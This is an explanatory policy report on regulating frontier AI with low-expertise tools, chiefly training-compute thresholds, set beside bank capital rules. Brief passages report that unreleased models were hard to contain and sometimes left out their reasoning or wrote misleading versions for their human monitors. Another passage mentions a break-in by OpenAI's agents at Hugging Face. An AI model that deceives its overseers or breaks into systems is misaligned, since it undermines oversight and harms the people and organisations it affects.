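# Governing frontier AI with tools that need little technical expertise

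## Why would a government want rules it can apply without understanding the models?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those that can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software. Laws define the frontier differently, usually by the amount of computation used in training. Few companies can afford to train such models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the leaders. These developers know much more about their models than any public body does. A government that wants to regulate them can hire people who can evaluate the models, or it can look for rules that work even when it knows less than the developers. Each of five tools has supporters who say it works this way: compute thresholds, mandatory transparency reports, incident reporting, liability, and the conditions that governments attach to their own purchases.

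### What developers know

A developer trains a model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the developer tracks its progress through the pretraining loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a test, which teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. The developer chooses the data and the rewards, pays for the computing, and tests the model throughout. Outsiders get only the finished model, if the developer releases it, and any documents the developer publishes with it.

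Some disclosures in December 2026 gave an idea of how much information AI developers normally keep private. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's pretraining loss curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. The charts included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Anthropic's strongest public model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing went into the Claude models. Developers usually keep that figure secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 noted in its report of his remarks, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).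 Several laws use the same figure to decide whom they cover.

A developer's public products are a poor guide to the models it has built. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that these models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests (Madison Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

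In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledged that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. It proposed to publish three things that an official would want to know but cannot observe from outside: how much of its research AI now performs, how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

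Developers do not fully understand their models either. Some people who spoke to Mills said that the most advanced internal models sometimes leave their reasoning out of the written record or write a misleading version for the humans who monitor them. A duty to report can therefore give a ministry only the knowledge that the company has.

### Why dependence matters

Technical dependence is a state's reliance on developers for the knowledge it needs to regulate them. Some dependence is ordinary, since agencies in every industry learn from the firms they oversee, but it becomes a problem in two ways.

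Whoever supplies the regulator's knowledge can shape the rules, even without lying. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea, listed three drawbacks of using loss, and made his own proposal. Both men may well be right about the technical points, but a ministry that wanted to write such a limit into law would have to take the loss curves, the choice of measure and the list of drawbacks from the companies it meant to regulate.

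The other problem is that a regulator may be unable to check a developer's claim. It can then accept the claim, which in effect lets the developer judge itself, or ignore it and perhaps discard the best information available. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), observed that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies choose. Accounts from within a company can also conflict. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, while an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost. An official who reads both accounts has little way to tell which is more accurate.

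Developers' advice does not always serve the developer. McCandlish argued for a lower legal threshold on training compute, and said it would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than of its rivals'. But IT之家 reported that he also said Anthropic has no access to its rivals' training figures. The comparison is therefore the company's belief, and a regulator without its own data cannot check it.

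### Rules that need no opinion about the model

A low-expertise tool is a rule or power that officials can apply without judging for themselves how a model works or how dangerous it is. For example, officials can enforce a reporting deadline by checking the date a company filed its report, whereas they would need biologists, machine-learning engineers and access to the model to find out whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen. Designing a low-expertise tool may still require a good deal of expertise, since somebody has to choose the number, the deadline or the list of events to report.

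The five tools divide the knowledge differently:

- A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, above which legal duties apply; the developer must count the steps, and the official has only to compare two numbers.
- A mandatory transparency report is a document on a model's uses, risks and tests that the developer must publish, so the developer must know the model, the official must know whether the document covers the required headings, and outside readers must judge whether it is any good.
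- Incident reporting obliges a developer to recognise that something has gone wrong and tell an agency, whose staff must be able to notice when several reports look alike.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, so the developer must work out beforehand how to avoid the harm while a court need understand it only afterwards, which is one of the grounds on which the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation.
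- Procurement conditions are terms that a government sets as a customer, and they require a purchasing officer to know what to ask for and whether the supplier has delivered it.

Some people think governments should build technical expertise instead. In *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review, John Nay and Troy Paredes urged agencies to recruit computer scientists, software engineers and AI researchers to work side by side with the agency's lawyers. They argue that many existing rules date from before advanced AI, and that deciding which details to revise takes people who know what the systems can do. Both men work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and want regulation to speed the adoption of AI as well as to control it. Their argument doesn't depend on that aim, however, because an agency that cannot tell what has changed in the technology will have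 trouble telling which of its rules are out of date.

### Technique, target or plan

How much a regulator must know depends heavily on what the rule specifies in advance. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, and David Lazer described management-based regulation in a 2003 paper. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply it to AI and contrast it with rules that prescribe what a firm must do or what result it must reach.

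The state can prescribe a technique, as the European Union's AI Act does when it sets requirements for the statistical properties of the data behind certain systems. Such a rule is easy to check, but whoever writes it must already know which technique works. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A developer could fully obey the ban and still produce a model that discriminates, because the model can learn the same pattern from postal codes.

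The state can also set a performance target and leave the method to the firm, but someone then has to define and measure the result. American car safety works partly this way. The federal road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasted this with AI, where the federal testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Money is only part of the difficulty. Coglianese and Crum point out that a braking system that uses AI can take the same test as any other, because everyone knows what brakes are for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the outputs that worry a regulator may be too many to list, hard to define, or impossible to monitor from outside.

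Management-based regulation requires a firm to identify the risks of its own product, write a plan for dealing with them, follow the plan, keep records and revise the plan as it learns. Governments have used this approach for food safety, toxic pollution and the security of chemical plants, where facilities differ too much for one set of instructions. The regulator does not need to know each plant as well as its managers do. The AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems, for which it requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. In frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks.

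Some evidence suggests that management-based regulation works. Coglianese and Crum cite research by Lori Bennear that found less toxic pollution in American states with planning laws, and a study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett that linked planning requirements in food production to fewer foodborne illnesses. In both cases, researchers could measure emissions or illnesses without having to judge the plans themselves. But the frontier AI harms that most concern governments are rare or have not happened yet, so a bad plan could go unnoticed for years. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms can "go through the motions" when producing their analyses, and say that regulators or third parties must therefore audit the plans. Auditors need to know the subject to tell a serious plan from an empty one. Management-based regulation therefore reduces the expertise a government needs to write rules, but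 enforcing them still requires some.

Most of the five tools use some part of this approach. Transparency reports rely on publication where a government could otherwise use an auditor, compute thresholds determine which developers have to plan, and incident reports show where a plan failed. Liability is different because it prescribes nothing in advance, so developers have to guess how a court will later judge them. In a procurement contract, the buyer can require a technique, a target or a plan.

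### When banks measured their own risk

Bank regulators have already tried basing rules on measurements supplied by the firms they regulate. A bank must fund part of its assets with capital, roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Riskier assets require more capital. The first Basel Accord, an international agreement of 1988, assigned assets one of five risk weights from zero to 100 per cent, and anyone could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. From 1996 banks could use their own models to measure market risk. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let them use models for credit risk too, and encouraged them to do so with the prospect of generally lower capital requirements.

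The arithmetic is simple enough to show. If a bank holds assets A₁, A₂ and so on, and each has a risk weight w, then:

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

leverage ratio = capital ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + …)

A bank with assets of 1,000 and capital of 40 has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent, however risky anyone judges the assets to be. If its models give the assets an average risk weight of 50 per cent, its risk-weighted ratio is 8 per cent. If new models lower the average weight to 25 per cent, the ratio rises to 16 per cent, even though the bank has raised no capital. A supervisor who doubts the new weights has to challenge the models, which for a large bank could contain several million estimated parameters.

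After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on Basel III, which kept the risk-weighted ratio and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent as a backstop. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England thought the leverage ratio should be the more important of the two for the largest banks. Their 2012 paper, *The dog and the frisbee*, compared how well the two ratios predicted failure among about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1 per cent level, while the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. In a statistical model that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

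Their explanation is overfitting. A model with many parameters and little data fits chance patterns in past data that may not recur, so it predicts badly. Banks estimated their credit models from 20 or 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle, and some market models from less than five. With so little data, a cruder measure may do better because it has fewer parameters to get wrong.

The same speech also reports a contrary result. In a sample of about 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional, 442 failed from 2007 onwards. The risk-weighted ratio was a statistically significant predictor of these failures, but the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks may be easier to model. Or American banks, which already had to meet a leverage ratio, may have responded to that rule by buying riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would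 reflect.

To separate the two explanations, they ran another test on the small banks. They fitted a model with five standard indicators of a bank's health to random samples, used it to predict failures among banks outside the sample, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the full model did worse than any single indicator, and even worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than one measure of liquidity. This supports using simple measures when data are scarce. It does not rule out that banks had adapted to the leverage rule, because they compared models of different sizes and did not look at what banks bought.

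The standard objection to a leverage ratio is that it encourages banks to take more risk. If a government bond and a speculative loan require the same capital, a bank that wants higher returns will prefer the loan. The rule then rewards the behaviour it exists to prevent, and the ratio loses its value as a warning. Regulators had introduced risk weights to avoid this. Haldane and Madouros accept the objection and propose to put the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio on a more equal footing, so that a bank which games one still has to satisfy the other. Their figures for the large banks also come from before 2008, when no international agreement required a leverage ratio. A measure that predicts well while few firms have a reason to manage it can predict less well once it becomes law.

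The case carries over to AI only in part. The uncertainty is at least as great, which by this reasoning favours simple rules. But bank regulators could choose among simple measures because they had the accounts of hundreds of failed banks. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and no comparable record of failures, so nobody can compare training compute, pretraining loss and other proxies (easily measured quantities that stand in for the risk itself) in the same way. Haldane and Madouros also wanted the shorter rulebook to be applied by fewer but much more experienced supervisors. They argued that simple rules depend heavily on the judgement of the people who choose and apply them, which is a caution for supporters of low-expertise tools.

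### Three things a simple rule can lose

Precision is how well a rule catches dangerous cases and leaves harmless ones alone. The leverage ratio for banks shows why no single number does both. Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis, while a ratio of around 4 per cent would have minimised missed failures and false alarms combined. Anyone setting a threshold for AI developers faces the same trade-off between kinds of error, with much less data.

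Adaptability is how quickly and cheaply a government can correct a rule when the technology changes. Banks were already exploiting the first Basel Accord's coarse rules during the 1990s, but its full replacement came in 2004, sixteen years after the original. Even when a rule consists of one number, how easily it can be corrected depends largely on who has the power to change the number and how soon they learn that it is wrong.

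Response to new risks is whether a tool covers, or at least reveals, a danger its drafters had not considered. Suppose a law's duties begin when a developer releases a model to the public. According to Mills, people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the company. The law would not cover those models, although Anthropic's own spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A legislature could amend the law quickly, so it might do well on adaptability. It would still fail on response to new risks if nothing in it gave officials a reason to learn that the models existed.

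## Can training compute identify the models that need oversight?

Rules that take effect when a developer releases a model don't cover the models it keeps for itself. A rule based on training compute can cover those too, because the developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing a model will take. Lawmakers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

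### Counting the operations

Training compute appeals to governments with few AI specialists because calculating it takes only arithmetic and no judgment about the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe the advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training and calculate it before release, at little cost. A developer that reduces compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies without anyone having to define a small company.

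A rule of thumb gives the compute of an ordinary pretraining run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, N counts only the active ones.

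Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of California's. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the calculation, but only because Meta published both numbers.

An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Training Llama 3.1 405B on A100s at full speed would have taken about 200,000 chip-weeks. (Meta used newer and faster chips.) Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, the run would have needed 500,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips for almost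 a year. A data-centre operator that rents chips to a developer knows how many it supplied and for how long, so it can tell an official the maximum amount of computing the developer could have done with them, without seeing any code or data.

This check is partial. Rental records do not show whether a developer used the computing power for one enormous training run, hundreds of small experiments, or answering customers' questions. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside operator to ask.

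### Where the laws draw the line

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it. In both kinds of case, officials have to assess the model itself, not just its training compute.

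In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. Developers of models above it had to notify the government, share safety test results and describe how they protected their models. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

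*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, describes how California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which defined frontier models by a compute threshold, and how Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a test of company size. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and has some duties. If the company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties, including publishing a safety framework.

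Neither number was based on evidence that models become dangerous at that point. The first model above 10²⁶ in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the American order's threshold was above every known model when the order was issued. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that nobody knows how much risk goes with a given amount of compute, so a threshold may cover too many models or too few.

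### What belongs in the total

The formula works well for a model whose developer used nearly all its compute for pretraining. Pretraining used to take 90 to 99 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, artificial training data, separate models that score a model's answers, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Epoch AI warns that regulatory compute counts often leave out this work even though it makes models more capable.

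Both laws are meant to count some of the compute used outside the original training run. A recital in the AI Act, an explanatory passage that precedes its articles, counts compute from all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later.

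Heim and Koessler favoured counting only pretraining compute. They noted that the research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the most it added in any case they knew of was 14 per cent. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, and it would be impractical for each of them to recount the compute. Their position was reasonable in 2024, but the argument that fine-tuning adds little compute has since weakened because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training.

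Counting only pretraining compute misses improvements made afterward. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its pretraining count would still be 10²⁵.

Counting everything creates different problems, and distillation is probably the hardest. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spends 10²⁴ having it write examples, and trains a small model on those examples with 8 × 10²⁴. The small model's total is 9 × 10²⁴ if it includes only the examples and its own training, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Including the large model's training raises the total to about 2.1 × 10²⁶, above both. This wider count would cover every small model trained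 on a large one's output, including many too weak to be a concern. But under the narrower count, a developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one that no threshold covers. And if the large model belongs to another company, the developer of the small one probably doesn't know how much compute went into it.

Gradual updates also complicate compute thresholds. Suppose a model takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and each later update takes another 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the compute is added up across updates, the third brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, and that version crosses California's threshold even though it may hardly differ from the one before. The simple formula also fails for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on some of them, using more operations per token. Whoever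 counts the compute must know how many attempts there were and whether to include the failed ones.

Heim and Koessler noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the exact method mattered little while the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. A model far above the threshold will stay above it under any sensible method. For models close to the threshold, as many important ones now seem to be, the method can determine which side they fall on. An official who receives the total needs little expertise, but the person who writes the accounting rules has to understand how developers train their models and notice when that changes.

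### A filter for closer scrutiny

The argument for using training compute has several steps. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower pretraining loss, following regular relationships known as scaling laws. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals, and their failures matter more because people rely on them more widely. Each step adds uncertainty. Heim and Koessler describe compute as a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks.

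They therefore want to use thresholds to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and to base most decisions about safeguards on the test results. A government could impose some precautions at the threshold, as long as it lifted any that proved unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also favour using thresholds to trigger scrutiny, and consider them among the best available ways to identify models that may be high-risk.

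If the threshold only triggers scrutiny, catching a harmless model does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. The harmless model's developer has to go through some paperwork and a set of tests, whereas the government may never learn of a dangerous model below the threshold. This is a reason to set the threshold low while the duties attached to it are light, but the reason weakens as legislators add more duties.

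Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. Training compute can be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training Llama on about 15 trillion took about 7.2 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. A threshold set between those figures would have applied to Falcon but not to the stronger Llama model.

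Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. If compute only selects models for a closer look, a mistaken selection does little harm. This answers the complaint about weak models above the threshold, but does much less to address capable models below it, which never get the closer look. Heim and Koessler expect other laws, such as rules on specialised models, to deal with some of these, and concede that better algorithms will gradually weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk.

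A group of academics wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. The report found compute the most attractive threshold among those based on a model's cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

### A line that drifts

A fixed threshold covers less over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a certain level of capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then after t years it takes:

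C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

The training compute needed to match a model trained at California's threshold would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. After about fifteen months, models below the European threshold could have a capability that only models above California's threshold had at the start. Lowering California's threshold tenfold would make up for the same fifteen months of progress.

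These figures assume that the gains are equal at every scale, which is unlikely. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. He gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer with a small budget would therefore gain less from the newest methods than the formula implies. This makes the first-year figure more reliable than the third-year one, which extrapolates to runs more than two hundred times smaller.

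Despite the drift, there may also be reasons to raise thresholds. Heim and Koessler would do so if experience showed that models just above the line posed little risk, or if cheaper computing brought in so many small developers that the cost of oversight exceeded the benefit. They would also consider how well society could withstand attacks and failures. For example, a model that could find serious flaws in software might become less dangerous once most companies had used similar models to repair their systems.

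As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the forecast is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. An agency with a small staff could register 165 models, since it would only need to check that each developer had filed its papers. Testing all of them closely would take much more work.

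Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch projected how much companies would spend on the largest training run, how much computing that would buy, and how each year's other models would be spread below the largest. The 2030 forecast ranges from 61 models in the conservative scenario to 528 in the aggressive one, depending heavily on whether investment continues to grow. The count excludes models that developers never reveal. It also treats versions built on the same pretraining run as one model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

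Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Only 14 to 16 models a year would qualify, and the number would stay fairly steady through 2028. This would keep the workload manageable, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which is likely to be a commercial secret. Whenever one company exceeded that run, the threshold would also rise for its rivals, and some of their next models would escape oversight without being any safer.

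### Anthropic's figures

These forecasts had to rely largely on outside estimates of training compute, and for Anthropic those estimates were too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them far less, according to IT之家. The models below that figure included some that had advanced the frontier. He said that much of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms, though compute remained an important foundation for AI research. He also expected that as AI does more of the research into algorithms, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs do not get much bigger.

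The figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification by McCandlish. SB 53 counts those stages too. So on Anthropic's own numbers, most of its 2026 models do not meet California's definition of a frontier model, and the law's duties for each new frontier model do not apply to them. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, pointed out that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

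Nesov's estimates show that even a well-informed outsider can be far off. He had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times California's threshold. After the disclosure he considered a figure about a quarter as large, which would put the models below the threshold. Part of the uncertainty was over what Anthropic had counted. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise 8-bit ones, and Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit calculations 4.4 times as fast. SB 53 counts either kind of calculation as one operation. An agency that relied on public estimates would have classified the models wrongly and had no reason to doubt the result.

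backslashN worried about the consequences for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, then clusters too small for inspectors to notice could train dangerous ones sooner. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. He guessed that a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods. That is an outsider's guess as well, but it is a fair warning against reading the disclosure as proof that compute no longer matters. Most of Anthropic's models could be below 10²⁶ while its most dangerous ones were above it.

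### The dispute over 10²⁵

McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone misses some capable models. He said that relying on it had left the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside regulation. OpenAI would have to confirm how much compute its models had used, since Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures. McCandlish said that Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

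In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. A covered developer's regular risk reports would have to address all the models it offers to outsiders, along with any much riskier ones it uses internally. The exact compute of each model matters less under this proposal, because if a developer meets the financial condition, one model above the compute threshold is enough for the law to cover the company and its other products.

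David Sacks, who previously advised the Trump administration on AI, thinks the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far too low. In November 2026 he said it was about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then apply to less capable ones, and small firms would find the cost harder to bear than large ones. He had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

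Sacks has a good point about a threshold based on compute alone. Suppose a company rents A100 chips at $1 an hour and runs them at 40 per cent of full speed. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 22 million chip-hours and cost around $22 million. Wages, data and failed experiments would add considerably to that, but a well-funded startup could afford it, and the price falls as chips improve. The startup would then have to file the same documents as a company with thousands of employees.

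But Anthropic's published proposal would not cover that startup unless it also had very large AI revenue or research spending. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a version of the bill last edited on September 29 also combined a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with a $500 million revenue test. The objection is therefore mostly wrong about how the proposal would affect startups today. Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because many more software companies may earn $500 million from AI in a few years, and almost all of them will be able to afford 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation, but that would not keep pace with an industry growing this fast.

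The hundredfold gap is also less certain than it looks. Four days after Sacks cited it, Anthropic disclosed that some frontier models had used less than a tenth of 10²⁷ FLOP. If dangerous capabilities appear in models of that size, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP leaves less than a tenfold margin, which efficiency gains could use up in little more than a year. Sacks may still be right about the largest models. To choose between the two numbers, a legislator would need to know which capabilities appear at which scale, which would mean asking the developers or testing the models.

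McCandlish's claim that a lower threshold would burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals does not contradict Sacks. A large developer may have more models to report but pay less for each, because it already employs people who test models and write safety documents. Whether the rule favours large companies depends mainly on the size test and the cost of the duties, and much less on whether the compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

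### Company size instead of model size

If so much depends on the size test, a legislature could drop compute and regulate companies by size alone. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for something close to this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They would base a law's duties on characteristics of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. They reason that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it guards its models, uses them internally, and decides to train the next one. A threshold for individual models captures little of this, and it encourages developers to design models that fall just below it.

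Officials already know how to apply tests based on a company's revenue or spending. Companies report revenue to tax authorities and investors, and auditors check it. With a revenue test, nobody has to decide how much of a large model's compute to attribute to a small one. A spending test is a little harder to apply, because someone must decide which salaries and computers count as AI research, but governments that offer tax relief for research make similar decisions every year. If Anthropic's compute falls while its spending rises, a spending test will still cover it.

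However, a revenue test would miss a new developer that raises billions from investors and trains a frontier model before it sells anything, while the spending test in Anthropic's framework would catch it. A legislature could instead set a lower revenue threshold for some duties. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a draft in the US House of Representatives that does this for companies that train frontier models, with one tier starting at $50 million in annual revenue and another at $500 million. The lower tier would cover more young companies, which would make it more open to Sacks's objection.

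A money threshold becomes outdated for the same reason as a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls sixfold in a year, so does the cost of that compute, and more companies can build one without spending enough to come under the law. Entity-based rules are good at keeping the present leaders covered, but they are weaker against a small laboratory that catches up cheaply, and they don't help an official decide which of a large company's models to examine first.

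### Measuring what a model can do

A more direct method would be to test models and regulate those with dangerous abilities. Anthropic says in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute. But they reject these tests as a first filter because the results come only after a model is trained and because testing is much harder than counting operations. The agency would also have to choose the tests and judge the results itself or let developers do both, and compute thresholds became popular largely because governments wanted to avoid that choice.

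Some measurements fall between compute and full capability tests. Effective compute multiplies the number of operations by an estimate of the algorithms' efficiency, so that a developer cannot stay under a threshold just by finding better methods. To calculate it, an official would need to know those methods and how much they help, and developers guard that knowledge even more closely than their compute figures. Pretraining loss is easier to record, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they break into computers.

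Capability also depends on how much computing a model uses after training. Many models do better on hard tasks when they can use more computing at run time (inference), for instance to reason longer or make more attempts. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models with larger computing allowances than usual. Raising the limits changed how capable the models appeared, how difficult the tasks they could solve were, and how fast the frontier seemed to be advancing. A capability threshold would therefore have to state how much computing testers may use. If the allowance were too low, testers could judge a model harmless that becomes dangerous when a customer pays for more computing.

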